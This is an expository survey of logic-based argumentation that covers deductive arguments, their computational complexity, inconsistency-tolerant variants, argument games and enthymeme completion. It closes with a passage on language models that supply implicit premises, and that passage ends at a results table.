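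¬E(Δ, ⊥) ∧ E(Δ, α) ∧ (g₁ → ¬E(Δ∖{δ₁}, α)) ∧ … ∧ (gₙ → ¬E(Δ∖{δₙ}, α))

Its first part requires the selected formulas to be consistent, its second requires them to entail α, and the rest requires that they no longer entail α if any one of them is removed.

Take Δ = {p, r, r → q} and the claim q, where p stands for "the speaker likes paprika". If we select all three formulas, they are consistent and entail q. But the condition for p fails, because p is selected and the other two formulas entail q on their own, so the encoding rejects the selection. If we select only r and r → q, every condition holds, including the condition for p, because p isn't selected. Each of these conditions has to begin with "gᵢ →" because otherwise the encoding would reject this correct support on the grounds that q follows without p.

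Putting ∃g₁ … ∃gₙ in front of the formula lets a solver determine whether any argument for α exists. Adding gᵢ as a condition tests whether δᵢ belongs to the support of some such argument, and adding ¬gᵢ instead tests whether some such argument omits it. For undercuts, Besnard and colleagues use one set of selection letters for the target and another for the attacker, whose claim is the negation of the target's selected premises.

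A tree needs a set of selection letters for each node. With n formulas and k nodes, the encoding adds at most n(k + 1) letters if the shape of the tree is given, and n(k + 1) + k² if the solver has to find the shape as well. According to Besnard and colleagues, the nesting of alternating quantifiers affects the difficulty of these formulas more than their length does, and in their encodings the nesting stays the same however large the tree is. But one has to choose k in advance, and the complete tree of ten incompatible formulas would need nearly ten million selection letters, so the method is more promising for single arguments and small trees. Besnard and colleagues give no running times for the encodings.

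### Searching for conflicts directly

Other methods take advantage of the structure of a conflict. Efstathiou and Hunter (2008) search over connection graphs. The method is easiest to follow when every formula in Δ is a clause:

1. Add the negation of the claim to Δ.
2. Link two clauses if one contains a letter and the other contains its negation.
3. Delete every clause that contains a letter or negated letter without a partner in another clause. Repeat this until there is nothing more to delete.
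4. Keep only the clauses that are connected, directly or through other clauses, to the negated claim.
5. Search what remains for minimal inconsistent sets that include the negated claim.

The deletions are safe because a clause with an unmatched letter cannot belong to a minimal inconsistent set. If it did, the rest of the set would be consistent, so some assignment would make all the other clauses true. Setting the unmatched letter to make this clause true as well would not make any of the others false, so the whole set would be consistent.

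Suppose the file on Jones also contains the rules that Members of Parliament sit on committees and that people who sit on committees receive an allowance. As clauses, these are ¬p ∨ c and ¬c ∨ a. Nothing contains ¬a, so we remove the second clause. Nothing then contains ¬c, so we remove the first. Entries about other politicians disappear in the fourth step unless a chain of shared letters connects them to the claim. The five original formulas remain, since each of their letters has a partner. This filtering can remove most of the work in a large knowledge base about many subjects, but it achieves little when everything is connected.

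Besnard, Grégoire, Piette and Raddaoui (2010) compute arguments by extracting minimal inconsistent sets. By the refutation test, the supports for α are the minimal inconsistent subsets of Δ ∪ {¬α} that contain ¬α, with ¬α removed. A simple way to extract a minimal inconsistent set is to start with an inconsistent set and remove each formula in turn, putting it back only if the remaining set is consistent.

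We can find an argument that the paper must keep quiet (q) by adding ¬q to the five Jones formulas, then removing formulas as long as the set stays inconsistent. Both p and p → ¬q can be removed. This leaves {r, r → ¬p, ¬p → q, ¬q}, which becomes consistent if any one formula is removed. The first three formulas are the premises of the colleague's argument.

The order of the removals matters. If we remove ¬p → q first, we end up with the conflict {p, r, r → ¬p}, which doesn't contain ¬q and so gives no argument for q. A program therefore has to look for conflicts that contain the negated claim, and deciding whether there is one is the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem of whether an argument exists. The number of conflicts can also be exponential, as in the office example. Still, the minimal inconsistent subsets of Δ itself determine all the canonical undercuts in every tree, so a program can find them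 once and reuse them at each node.

The thesis *Computational aspects of formal argumentation* develops algorithms for ASPIC+ and assumption-based argumentation, and its prototypes have promising running times. These systems usually apply an explicit list of rules, so the results don't establish that a program for full classical logic would do equally well.

### Easier languages

Some restrictions on the formulas make consistency and entailment easy to test. One is to allow only Horn clauses, in which at most one letter occurs without a negation. Facts such as r and rules such as "if a and b, then c" are Horn clauses, as is the statement that two things are not both true. Another is to allow only clauses with at most two letters, negated or not. All five Jones formulas can be written this way. For example, ¬p → q is equivalent to p ∨ q.

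Creignou and colleagues classify many such languages, in which both the claim and the formulas in Δ are conjunctions of permitted clauses. These are their main results for the languages just described, with the results for two languages from *Complexity of logic-based argumentation in Post's framework*:

| Formulas allowed | Checking an argument | Existence of an argument | Relevance of a formula |
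|---|---|---|---|
| All formulas | DP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Conjunctions of Horn clauses, or of clauses with at most two letters | in P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Formulas with only "and" and "or" | DP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Conjunctions of letters without negation | in P | in P | in P |

With Horn clauses or two-letter clauses, the oracle is no longer necessary, but one still has to choose the right subset of Δ. Creignou and colleagues' proof of how hard this choice can be resembles, slightly simplified, a problem about committees. Each committee must send exactly one of its three members to the same meeting, and people may sit on several committees. For each committee, Δ contains three formulas, one for each possible delegate. One of the first committee's formulas is c₁ ∧ a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬d, which means that Ann attends, Bob and Dan do not, and the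 committee has met its obligation. The claim is that every committee has met its obligation. Checking a proposed selection only requires looking for people who are supposed both to attend and to stay away, but finding a selection that works may require trying a great many of the 3ᵏ combinations for k committees.

One advantage of these two languages for argument trees is that one can also check canonical undercuts in polynomial time. The claim of a canonical undercut, ¬⋀Φ, is usually not a Horn formula even if all the premises in Φ are. But Ψ entails ¬⋀Φ exactly when Ψ ∪ Φ is inconsistent, and testing this involves only Horn formulas.

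The last two rows of the table are less useful. Formulas without negation never conflict, so no argument has a counterargument. *Complexity of logic-based argumentation in Post's framework* states that its tractable languages have little practical relevance. It predicts that restricted languages will also make warrant easier to decide, but does not work out the details. Faster checks alone do not shorten the branches or reduce the number of objections.

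### When one part of the problem is small

A worst-case result may be too pessimistic if real claims are short or real knowledge bases are small. Mahmood, Meier and Schmidt (2021) examine this possibility in *Parameterized Complexity of Logic-Based Argumentation in Schaefer's Framework*. They call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) · |x|ᶜ, where k is the size of one chosen part of the input, such as the claim, f is a function that depends only on k and may grow very quickly, |x| is the length of the whole input, and c is a constant.

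With the claim's size as the parameter, the existence problem is fixed-parameter tractable for some languages, but for others it remains Σ₂ᵖ-hard even for claims of a fixed size. The fête example shows why a short claim may not help. We can add β → s to Δ, where s stands for "the fête will succeed", and look for an argument for s instead of β. The claim is now a single letter, but the search is as hard as before because the complicated formula has moved into Δ.

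A small knowledge base helps more. With n formulas there are 2ⁿ candidate supports, so if each can be checked in polynomial time, trying them all is fixed-parameter tractable in n. This covers Horn clauses and two-literal clauses. In languages without polynomial-time checks, entailment remains hard. Mahmood and colleagues find the same division between languages when they check a given argument and take the size of its support as the parameter.

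Given these results, this kind of argumentation is better suited to applications where one can first select a small set of relevant formulas. A set of 20 formulas has about a million subsets, which a computer can go through quickly if each is easy to check, but each additional formula doubles the number of subsets.

### Predicate logic

Many arguments are about general statements, such as whether a hospital should adopt a drug for all patients of a certain type. Besnard and Hunter extend their theory to predicate logic. The definitions of arguments, canonical undercuts and trees hardly change, and trees remain finite. For instance, ⟨{∀x α[x]}, α[a]⟩ is an argument that a has a property because everything has it. One can undercut it with the premise ¬α[b], that some other thing b lacks the property, without disputing the claim about a.

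No algorithm can decide consistency and entailment for all formulas of predicate logic. If Φ entails α, a systematic search for proofs will eventually find one, but otherwise the search may continue forever. A program can therefore confirm that premises entail a claim, but it cannot always confirm that they are consistent or that none is superfluous. A finite argument tree exists, but there is no general method for constructing it.

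An obvious response is to replace each general statement with its instances for the things that Δ names, which turns everything into propositional logic. Besnard and Hunter warn that this can create arguments that should not exist. Suppose that Δ names only a and b and contains two general rules. According to one, whatever is P and Q is also R or S. According to the other, whatever is Q, R and S is also T. It does not follow that every P is T. But Δ may happen to contain further facts about the two named things:

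- Qa and Ra ∨ Sa → Ta, which together with the rules entail Pa → Ta
- Sb and Pb → Qb ∧ Rb, which together with the rules entail Pb → Tb.

Both instances of "every P is T" now follow, each for its own accidental reason. Anyone who equates the general claim with these two instances will think there is an argument for it.

For simple languages, one can avoid the mistake by adding a name for a possible counterexample. To test whether Δ supports "every P is T", one adds a name c, about which Δ contains no particular facts, and checks whether the premises are consistent with c being P but not T. Here they are, so there is no argument for the claim. Finitely many instances are enough to test consistency if the premises use only "for all", applied to whole formulas, as in "every country with an unstable government is a credit risk", and contain no function symbols (expressions such as "the mother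 of x"). The number of instances can still be large. With 100 names, a rule with four variables has 100 million instances.

Outside such languages, a program has to stop searching at some point and treat any undercut it has not found as absent. Its trees are then incomplete, and it may mark a defeated argument as undefeated, or the reverse.

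## Arguing without checking consistency and minimality

Besnard and Hunter's definition requires a speaker to check, before speaking, that her premises are consistent and that none is superfluous. In full classical logic both checks can take a great deal of computation, and hardly anyone makes them. In a meeting, people say what seems relevant, and if someone's premises contradict each other, somebody else points it out. D'Agostino and Modgil develop a theory of this practice in *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic* (2018). They cite Socrates, who questioned people until they contradicted themselves, and Galileo's dialogue in which one character shows another that Aristotle's account of falling bodies leads to a contradiction.

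### What goes wrong without the checks

One can't simply delete the consistency and minimality conditions. Suppose that Δ contains the three formulas in conflict over Simon Jones, p, r and r → ¬p, along with an unrelated formula s, "the paper appears on Sundays". Under the standard definition, nothing attacks s. Without the consistency condition, ⟨{p, r, r → ¬p}, ¬s⟩ counts as an argument, by explosion, and attacks s. Every argument that has a premise now has an attacker of this kind, so under direct undercut the grounded extension contains only arguments for tautologies and no longer includes the argument for s.

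In 2012 Martin Caminada, Walter Carnielli and Paul Dunne proposed two postulates against such contamination. Non-interference requires that adding a knowledge base that shares no letters with Δ leaves the conclusions about Δ's letters unchanged. Crash resistance requires that no knowledge base makes every unrelated base irrelevant when the two are merged.

Dropping minimality can cause trouble when the premises are ranked. Suppose that p is more reliable than a contrary report ¬p, and that s is as reliable as p. Under the democratic comparison, {¬p} is weaker than {p}, so its attack on p fails. But {s, ¬p} is not weaker than {p}, because s is not weaker than p, so its attack succeeds. Someone who denies that Jones is a member can therefore make the denial strong enough to succeed by adding an unneeded premise about the Sunday paper.

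### Premises and suppositions

In D'Agostino and Modgil's account, an argument is a triple ⟨Φ, Γ, α⟩. Φ contains the premises, which the speaker holds true, and Γ contains suppositions, which she adopts only for the sake of argument. Φ and Γ are disjoint subsets of Δ. Together they must entail the claim α, but they need not be consistent or minimal, and α may be the contradiction ⊥.

There are two ways to attack:

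- An argument whose claim is the negation of a formula attacks every argument that has this formula as a premise.
- An argument for ⊥ attacks every argument that has one of its suppositions as a premise.

Nobody can attack a supposition, since the speaker does not vouch for it. If the premises are ranked, an attack fails when the attacking argument is weaker than the premise it targets. But an argument of the form ⟨∅, Γ, ⊥⟩ always succeeds, because it shows that the formulas in Γ contradict each other without using any of the critic's own beliefs, and no ranking can make them consistent.

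The theory also limits what each side may suppose. Someone who criticises a set of arguments may suppose any premise that occurs in the set, while someone defending the set may suppose only the premises of the criticism they are answering. This is because one unanswered attack is enough to make the set indefensible, so the critic doesn't have to put forward a whole position.

Suppositions also solve the foreign commitment problem. The colleague argues that Jones has resigned and so is not a member. With direct undercuts, the editor can reply that Jones is a member and so has not resigned, which is the argument ⟨{p, r → ¬p}, ¬r⟩. But this reply adopts the colleague's rule that resigning ends membership. If a third person objects that a resignation takes effect only at the end of the month, the editor has to defend a rule he may never have believed. In the new form of the reply, ⟨{p}, {r →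 ¬p}, ¬r⟩, he only supposes the rule. For the same reason, the final conclusions of an accepted set are the claims of only those arguments that have no suppositions.

Canonical undercuts already avoid foreign commitments, because they never share a premise with their target. The editor's canonical reply is ⟨{p}, ¬(r ∧ (r → ¬p))⟩. Its claim is equivalent to (r → ¬p) → ¬r, the result of moving the supposition into the claim as a condition. D'Agostino and Modgil reject this move in general. A material conditional is a poor way to express "this follows if we suppose that", since denying the conditional means asserting the supposition. Such a claim also contradicts the target's premises only jointly, whereas D'Agostino and Modgil's attack is on the premise r. Joint attacks can result in a graph with contradictory accepted premises, as the example of Ann, Bob and the job showed.

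### An inconsistent argument exposed

Take the speaker who denied both "if Robin is right, Quiniou is right" and "if Slaney was there, Robin is right". Let a stand for "Quiniou is right", b for "Robin is right", c for "Slaney was there" and x for "I am the Pope". Unlike the standard definition, this account counts his inference to x as an argument, and the exchange goes as follows:

1. The speaker argues ⟨{¬(b → a), ¬(c → b)}, ∅, x⟩: both conditionals are false, so I am the Pope.
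2. A critic answers ⟨∅, {¬(b → a), ¬(c → b)}, ⊥⟩: suppose that both your denials are true. By the first, Robin is right, and by the second, she is wrong.
3. The speaker has no reply, because the critic has put forward no premise that he could attack.

Therefore, no admissible set can contain the speaker's argument. He can still withdraw one denial and keep the other. For instance, the critic's objection does not attack ⟨{¬(b → a)}, ∅, b⟩, which concludes from the first denial that Robin is right. The speaker also learns from the exchange which statements clash, which he would not learn if a rule barred the argument in advance.

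A critic can raise the same kind of objection against several arguments together. Suppose that a lawyer has told the paper that it must keep quiet if Jones is a member (p → q), but the editor still believes that it need not (p → ¬q). A careless journalist argues on Monday from p and p → ¬q that the paper need not keep quiet, and on Tuesday from p and p → q that it must. Each argument is consistent, but their combined premises are not, so the critic can object with ⟨∅, {p, p → q, p → ¬q}, ⊥⟩.

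In the standard account, the critic would need an argument from two of these formulas against the third. If p is the least reliable, the two arguments that use p are too weak, and only ⟨{p → q, p → ¬q}, ¬p⟩ succeeds. Someone who misses that argument may accept both of the journalist's conclusions. It seems much easier to notice that "we must" and "we need not" contradict each other and to combine their premises.

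### Rationality from a partial collection of arguments

Earlier proofs of the rationality postulates assumed that the graph contains every argument from Δ. D'Agostino and Modgil require only that the collection of arguments people have actually constructed meets three conditions:

1. If φ is a premise of some argument in the collection, ⟨{φ}, ∅, φ⟩ is in the collection.
2. If an argument is in the collection, so is every version of it that divides the same formulas differently into premises and suppositions.
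3. If the collection contains arguments without suppositions for a claim and for its negation, it also contains an argument for ⊥ from the premises of one of them or of both together.

It follows that no admissible set has contradictory claims. Suppose that one did. By the third condition there is an argument for ⊥ from premises that occur in the set, and by the second there is a version in which all these premises are suppositions. This version attacks a member of the set, the attack succeeds, and nothing can answer it. The set is therefore not admissible after all. ∎

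The proof does not depend on how the premises are ranked, so it holds for any ranking. Modgil and Prakken's earlier result needed the full set of arguments and some conditions on the ranking. The new result also covers every admissible set, not just the complete ones, which is useful in a debate, where nobody lists everything that a position could defend.

Closure has to be weaker because people do not draw every conclusion that follows from what they accept. If the claims of some arguments in a complete extension together entail α, the extension contains an argument for α from those arguments' premises, provided that somebody has constructed one.

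Taken literally, the second condition can require a lot of work, since an argument from ten formulas has 1,024 versions. D'Agostino and Modgil reply that relabelling takes no further reasoning and that people will not need to list all the versions in practice, but they do not say which ones are necessary.

### Protection against irrelevant contradictions

The same device also handles the Sunday paper example. The argument ⟨{p, r, r → ¬p}, ∅, ¬s⟩ still attacks s, but ⟨∅, {p, r, r → ¬p}, ⊥⟩ attacks that argument. Nothing can attack this second argument, so it belongs to every complete extension and defends s.

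To turn this into a general theorem, D'Agostino and Modgil use a fact about classical logic. If Φ entails α, and some formulas in Φ share no letters with α or with the rest of Φ, then either those formulas are jointly inconsistent or the rest of Φ entails α. Their fourth condition is that if the collection contains an argument for α with such unrelated premises, it also contains either the argument for ⊥ from those premises or the argument for α from the remaining ones.

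They then prove both non-interference and crash resistance for complete extensions, given two assumptions about the ranking. The first is that adding unrelated premises never makes an argument stronger, which rules out the trick with {s, ¬p}. The second is that every inconsistent set has at least one member that is not stronger than the set's argument for ⊥. Comparing arguments by their weakest premise satisfies both. The theorem also assumes that people construct the same arguments from a knowledge base whether or not it is part of a larger one. This is an idealisation, since people have less time for each part of a larger knowledge base.

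Checking for unrelated premises is a much weaker test than checking for minimality. It identifies the fondness for paprika as irrelevant to the speaker's retirement, because that premise shares no letter with the others. But it misses the redundancy in {p, p → r, p → q, r → ((p → q) → q)}. A three-step derivation of q uses all four formulas, although p and p → q are enough.

### Reasoning to a limited depth

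D'Agostino and Modgil propose that a person construct the arguments she uses with proofs made of simple steps, such as inferring ψ from φ → ψ and φ, or from φ ∨ ψ and ¬φ. Only one rule uses temporary assumptions. It lets her consider the cases φ and ¬φ separately and keep whatever follows in both. D'Agostino and Modgil write the proofs in the style of Raymond Smullyan's tableaux, as trees that branch each time this rule splits a proof into cases. The depth of a proof is the largest number of splits on any branch.

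The colleague's argument that the paper must keep quiet has depth 0, because she only applies one rule after another. The argument for ¬p from p → q and p → ¬q has depth 1, because one must first consider what happens if p is true. Someone may therefore miss this argument but still notice the contradiction in the journalist's conclusions, which requires no case split.

For each fixed depth k, an algorithm can decide in O(n^(k+2)) steps whether a conclusion follows, where n is the number of symbols in the formulas. As k grows, the method approaches full classical logic. With suitable restrictions, the proofs never include a removable premise that is unrelated to the others and to the claim, so the postulates hold at any depth without the assumption about adding unrelated premises.

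However, the guarantee covers only contradictions that can be derived within the chosen depth. For example, four statements about a party cannot all be true: at least one of Ann and Bob came, Bob did not come without Ann, Ann did not come without Bob, and they did not both come. But each is an "or" statement about two people, and no rule applies until one supposes that Ann came or that she didn't. A reasoner at depth 0 cannot make such suppositions, so it accepts all four. D'Agostino and Modgil show that when premises are ranked in layers, the stable extensions correspond to Brewka's preferred subtheories, except that "consistent" means only that no contradiction can be derived within the chosen depth.

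### Games and labels

One can also test whether a particular argument is acceptable by playing out a dispute about it. Federico Castagna's *Dialectical Argument Game Proof Theories for Classical Logic* (in D'Agostino, D'Asaro and Larese's special issue *Advances in Argumentation in AI*, 2023) defines games for this. A proponent opens with the argument being tested, and the players then take turns, giving one argument per turn. The opponent must attack one of the arguments the proponent currently relies on, and may suppose any of those arguments' premises. The proponent must attack one of the opponent's arguments, may suppose only that argument's premises, and must be winning again after the move. Either player may return to an earlier point in the dispute.

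Castagna proves that, in a finite graph, the proponent can win exactly when the argument belongs to an admissible set. A second version of the game tests membership of the grounded extension in the same way. The two versions differ mainly in which player may not repeat an argument on the same line of the dispute. In the game for admissible sets, the opponent may not repeat, so the proponent can defend either formula in a deadlock such as {a, ¬a}. The proponent can defend neither formula in the game for the grounded extension, where the ban applies to the proponent instead. In Besnard and Hunter's trees, the ban applies to both sides.

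Suppositions allow an objection to lose its basis during the game, which does not happen in ordinary argument games. For example, let p mean that someone is a member and r that he has resigned. If the proponent is defending p but has relied on r in another reply, the opponent can take r as a supposition and object with ⟨{r → ¬p}, {r}, ¬p⟩. If the proponent later replaces that other reply with one that does not use r, the game removes the objection and everything that followed from it. The objection may return if the proponent relies on r again.

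The proponent never has to check whether her arguments conflict with each other. If they conflicted, the opponent could suppose their premises, derive ⊥ and win. Games for ordinary graphs need extra rules to be as efficient. Castagna also shortens the game for admissible sets by forbidding the opponent to reuse an argument that the proponent has already defeated and that nothing has since defended.

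Castagna's earlier paper on labelling, in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca et al., 2021), evaluates many arguments together. It adapts a procedure that first labels every argument "in" and then corrects the labels one at a time to "out" or "undecided". An attack may rely on supposing the premises of arguments currently labelled "in", so each correction can remove the basis for an earlier correction. However, arguments for ⊥ without premises are safely "in" from the start and expose conflicts immediately. Castagna expects this to reduce the search, but neither paper reports running times, so it isn't clear how much time the shortcuts save.

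### Every valid sequent as an argument

Ofer Arieli and Christian Straßer reached a similar position in 2015 from proof theory, the study of formal proofs. A sequent is an expression Γ ⇒ α that can be derived when the formulas in Γ entail α. In sequent-based argumentation, every derivable sequent counts as an argument, with Γ as its support. The approach doesn't use suppositions, and its base logic need not be classical.

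The attack rules then have to deal with inconsistent supports, which the consistency condition excluded before. The survey by Arieli and colleagues includes a rule for this, called consistency undercut. If Γ is inconsistent, ¬⋀Γ is a tautology, so one can derive it without premises. The resulting sequent, ⇒ ¬⋀Γ, attacks every argument whose support includes Γ. In the would-be Pope's case, this sequent means that his two denials cannot both be true. Like the critic's reply in the exchange above, it has no premises, so nothing attacks it.

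Arieli and colleagues apply consistency undercut to {p, q, ¬p ∨ ¬q, r}, where the first three formulas conflict and r is unrelated to them. The inconsistent argument from those three to ¬r attacks r, but a consistency undercut defeats it, so r is in the grounded extension. When the rule is used with direct undercut on a finite knowledge base, a claim has an argument in the grounded extension exactly when the same argument for it belongs to every stable extension.

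Consistency undercut exposes contradictions only within a single argument's support. If the journalist contradicts himself across two arguments, the sequent approach relies on direct undercuts to separate them, so someone must have derived the right ones. A related technique, which Arieli and colleagues call dynamic proofs, takes account of the order in which people find arguments. One can derive an argument and later retract it when a counterargument turns up.

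Attack rules can also handle some cases for which classical argumentation needed a ranking. In an example that the survey takes from John Horty, one ought not to eat a meal with one's fingers, but if the meal is asparagus, one ought to. The base logic is a logic of obligation. A special attack rule lets an argument that applies the asparagus rule attack any argument that uses the general rule about meals, because the two obligations conflict and the asparagus rule has the more specific condition. The conclusion at a meal of asparagus is therefore that one ought to use one's fingers. The drawback is that somebody has to design a suitable attack rule for each kind of exception.

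### What one gives up

Dropping the checks allows many more arguments. The number of subsets of the original Jones knowledge base that can be supports rises from 20 under the standard definition to all 32. If each of the five formulas may be a premise, a supposition or neither, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, even before choosing a claim. A complete graph would therefore be harder to draw, and dropping the checks saves work only for people or programs that construct a few arguments as they need them.

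Supports that haven't been checked for minimality are also less informative. Every premise in a minimal support is needed to derive the conclusion, so an objection to any of them damages the argument. In the four-premise derivation of q above, refuting p → r leaves q as well supported as before. The defender then has to notice that a shorter argument is available, which the minimality check would have helped to show.

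The existence of an argument also means less. Under the standard definition, it shows that some consistent subset of Δ entails the claim. Without the consistency condition, it shows only that Δ as a whole entails the claim. This is easier to check, but an inconsistent Δ entails every claim.

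## From written arguments to formulas

Every example so far began with formulas. To apply the theory to a newspaper column or a debate, somebody must first find the arguments, translate them into formulas and supply the unstated premises. Argument mining programs can pick out the premises and claims in a text and record which arguments support or attack which, but translating the arguments and supplying the missing premises are harder.

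An argument with an unstated premise or claim is an enthymeme. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) traces the word to Aristotle's *Prior Analytics*. In Besnard and Hunter's terms, the stated premises Φ do not entail the claim α, so ⟨Φ, α⟩ is not yet an argument. The inference about Chemnitz and the Olympics was an enthymeme, and so are most everyday arguments, because people omit what they expect their listeners to know. Some of what they omit is commonsense knowledge, such as that a dropped egg will probably break. *Understanding Enthymemes in Argument Maps* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2024) distinguishes this from knowledge that only a particular group shares, such as two old friends' memories of an event.

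### A strike on the metro

Ann tells Bob that the metro is efficient, so they should take it. Bob answers that there is a strike. The example is adapted from *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments*, which states all the premises of both arguments. Let e stand for "the metro is efficient", u for "we should take the metro" and s for "there is a strike on the metro".

1. Ann has stated a premise, e, and a claim, u. Bob has stated only the premise s.
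2. Since e does not entail u, Ann's argument needs a further premise. Adding e → u gives ⟨{e, e → u}, u⟩.
3. Bob presumably means that a strike makes the metro inefficient. Adding s → ¬e gives ⟨{s, s → ¬e}, ¬e⟩.
4. Bob's claim negates Ann's premise e, so his argument is a direct undercut of hers.

But suppose the staff are running the trains and refusing to collect fares, and Bob knows this. The premise to add is then s → f, where f stands for "the metro is free today". Bob's words are the same as in the first case, but his premises are now consistent with Ann's, so he has no counterargument and is probably agreeing with her.

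The choice of Ann's missing premises also matters. If we gave her the assumption ¬s and the rule e ∧ ¬s → u, Bob's report, ⟨{s}, s⟩, would undercut her argument without any added premises.

Logic narrows the choice only a little. If e and some further premise x entail u, then x entails e → u. So e → u is the weakest premise that completes Ann's argument, and it is always available, but it gives no reason why an efficient metro is worth taking. Symbolic methods usually find a more informative premise by abduction from a knowledge base, which assumes that the base already contains suitable formulas. *An Axiomatic Study of the Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding* (2024) argues that this can produce many completions with no means of comparing them. The paper proposes measures of their quality, and allows a completion to drop information as well as add it.

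### Stated and unstated parts of an argument map

Ben-Naim and colleagues start from an argument map, which they expect argument mining to provide. Each node has one text for its premise and another for its claim, either of which may be empty, and the links between nodes have labels for support and attack. The proposal has three steps:

1. Translate every stated premise and claim into classical logic.
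2. Represent whatever is unstated by default rules, as in Reiter's default logic.
3. Combine the results into a default argument for each node and analyse the map.

A default argument has four parts: stated premises, unstated premises, stated claims and unstated claims. The unstated premises connect the stated premises to the stated claims. The unstated claims connect the stated claims to other arguments they support or attack. The premises and their rules must together yield exactly one set of conclusions, and so must the claims and their rules.

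The main example is a debate about cars. Argument 2 supports argument 1, and argument 4 supports argument 2. Argument 3 attacks argument 1, and argument 5 attacks argument 2.

| | Stated premise | Unstated premises | Stated claim | Unstated claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Cars are bad for health; if so, cities should ban them. | Cities should ban cars. | none |
| 2 | Cars pollute. | If cars pollute, they are bad for health. | Cars are bad for health. | none |
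| 3 | none | Cars are vital for getting around cities. | Cars are vital for getting around cities. | If so, cities should not ban them. |
| 4 | none | Internal combustion engines pollute. | Internal combustion engines pollute. | If so, cars pollute. |
| 5 | There is legislation. | If so, all new cars will soon be electric. | All new cars will soon be electric. | If so, cars do not pollute. |

The last column explains links that are unclear in the stated text. "All new cars will soon be electric" contradicts "cars pollute" only once the rule connecting the two claims is added. An opponent can also block that rule without disputing the legislation or its effect on new cars, for instance by pointing out that old cars will stay on the road for years. Arguments 4 and 5 lead to opposite conclusions about whether cars pollute, a conflict that appears in the logical version but not in the map.

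The formulas also lose information. "Cars do not pollute" omits the word "soon", so a prediction about future cars contradicts a statement about present ones. A more detailed translation can introduce other errors. Ben-Naim and colleagues translate "quantitative easing causes inflation, which is highly undesirable" as (quantitative_easing → inflation) ∧ ¬inflation. The second part means that there is no inflation, not that inflation is bad. The formula therefore entails that there is no quantitative easing, but the speaker meant that it should stop.

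If the translation and the rules are right, a program can check whether each node's premises are consistent, whether its claim follows and whether the labels on the links are correct. Ben-Naim and colleagues specify what the logical version of a map should look like, but leave the automatic translation, the source of the commonsense rules and the algorithms for finding them to future work.

### Generating a graph or fitting formulas to one

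*Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* distinguishes two tasks. For a generative graph, one starts from a knowledge base and constructs the arguments and attacks. For a descriptive graph, one starts from a graph that somebody has already drawn, perhaps while listening to a debate, and finds premises and a claim for each node. The chosen premises then form the knowledge base.

The same premises can give very different graphs. *Some Options for Instantiation of Bipolar Argument Graphs with Deductive Arguments*, Hunter's 2023 paper, has an example in which Ann goes to a party if Bob does not, Bob goes if Chris does not, and Chris goes if Ann does not:

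- ⟨{¬b, ¬b → a}, a⟩: Bob is not going, so Ann is.
- ⟨{¬c, ¬c → b}, b⟩: Chris is not going, so Bob is.
- ⟨{¬a, ¬a → c}, c⟩: Ann is not going, so Chris is.

Each claim denies a premise of one of the other arguments, so the attacks form a ring. In a descriptive graph of this three-way dispute, the only admissible set is the empty one. But the six premises have seven maximal consistent subsets, so by Cayrol's theorem the graph of all arguments built from these premises has seven stable extensions under direct undercut. In one of these extensions, Ann stays away and the other two go.

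A descriptive graph can also help find missing premises. In another of Hunter's examples, two symptoms, x₁ and x₂, support the diagnosis d, and an alternative diagnosis v attacks it. One way to fill in the graph is to use ⟨{x₁, x₂, x₁ ∧ x₂ → d}, d⟩ for the diagnosis and ⟨{x₁, x₁ → v}, v⟩ for the alternative. These arguments do not conflict, because the patient could have both diseases. Hunter's other version adds the premise ¬v to the first argument and changes its rule to x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬v → d, so that v contradicts a premise. If the person who drew the attack understood the debate, the attack is evidence that the doctor was assuming ¬v.

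### Support between deductive arguments

Besnard and Hunter's trees contain only attacks, but people also back up each other's premises. Suppose that k stands for "Jones is on the official list of members". The argument ⟨{k, k → p}, p⟩ then supports the editor's premise that Jones is a Member of Parliament. Hunter's paper covers graphs with both relations and offers several conditions that one can impose on a support link:

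- The supporter's claim is consistent with the target's premises.
- The premises of both arguments are consistent together.
- The supporter's claim is one of the target's premises.
- The supporter's claim entails one or more of the target's premises.
- The supporter's claim entails all of the target's premises.

The argument from the official list meets every condition except the last, because p does not entail the editor's other premise, p → ¬q. Requiring a supporter to establish every premise at once seems too strict for most debates.

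For an attack link, Hunter suggests that most applications should require the attacker's claim to be inconsistent with the target's premises and not to entail the target's claim or any single premise. This rule is meant to keep attack and support apart, but it excludes some standard attacks. The colleague's claim ¬p entails the editor's premise p → ¬q, because a material conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Her objection that Jones has resigned therefore breaks the rule, even though it is a standard direct undercut. This example refutes Hunter's statement that all direct undercuts satisfy the rule. The canonical version of her objection does satisfy it, because ¬(p ∧ (p → ¬q)) entails neither premise.

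Hunter gives a third label, "ambiguous", to links that are neither simply support nor simply attack. In his example, a food tastes good if it is salty or sweet but not both. "It is salty" therefore helps to establish that the food tastes good if the food is not sweet, but undermines that claim if it is.

In *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026) take the arguments from a debate as given and use no logic to connect premises with claims. In their approach, a set of arguments supports another argument if the sentences in the set include all of that argument's premises. This covers cases where several speakers each supply one premise, which Hunter's links between pairs of arguments cannot express directly. They also let someone reject an unattacked argument simply because they doubt it. For example, if Alex says that a violin is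 a Stradivarius, a listener can decline to believe this without having a counterargument.

### Supplying premises with language models

Language models can supply missing premises without a prepared knowledge base. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the model DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and ask for one to three statements that lead from the premise to the claim. A parser turns every sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and fixed rules turn the graph into a propositional formula. Different sentences rarely produce identical propositional letters, so the program merges letters whose wording is similar enough and uses a smaller language model to detect contradictory ones. A solver then tests for entailment.

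They tested this on two datasets, ARCT, which consists of arguments with a missing premise, and ANLI, which consists of short stories with a missing explanation. The table gives the share of 250 items in each dataset for which the solver found that the claim followed:

| Premises added | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated statement | 62.4% | 48.0% |
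| Two generated statements | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated statements | 71.6% | 56.0% |

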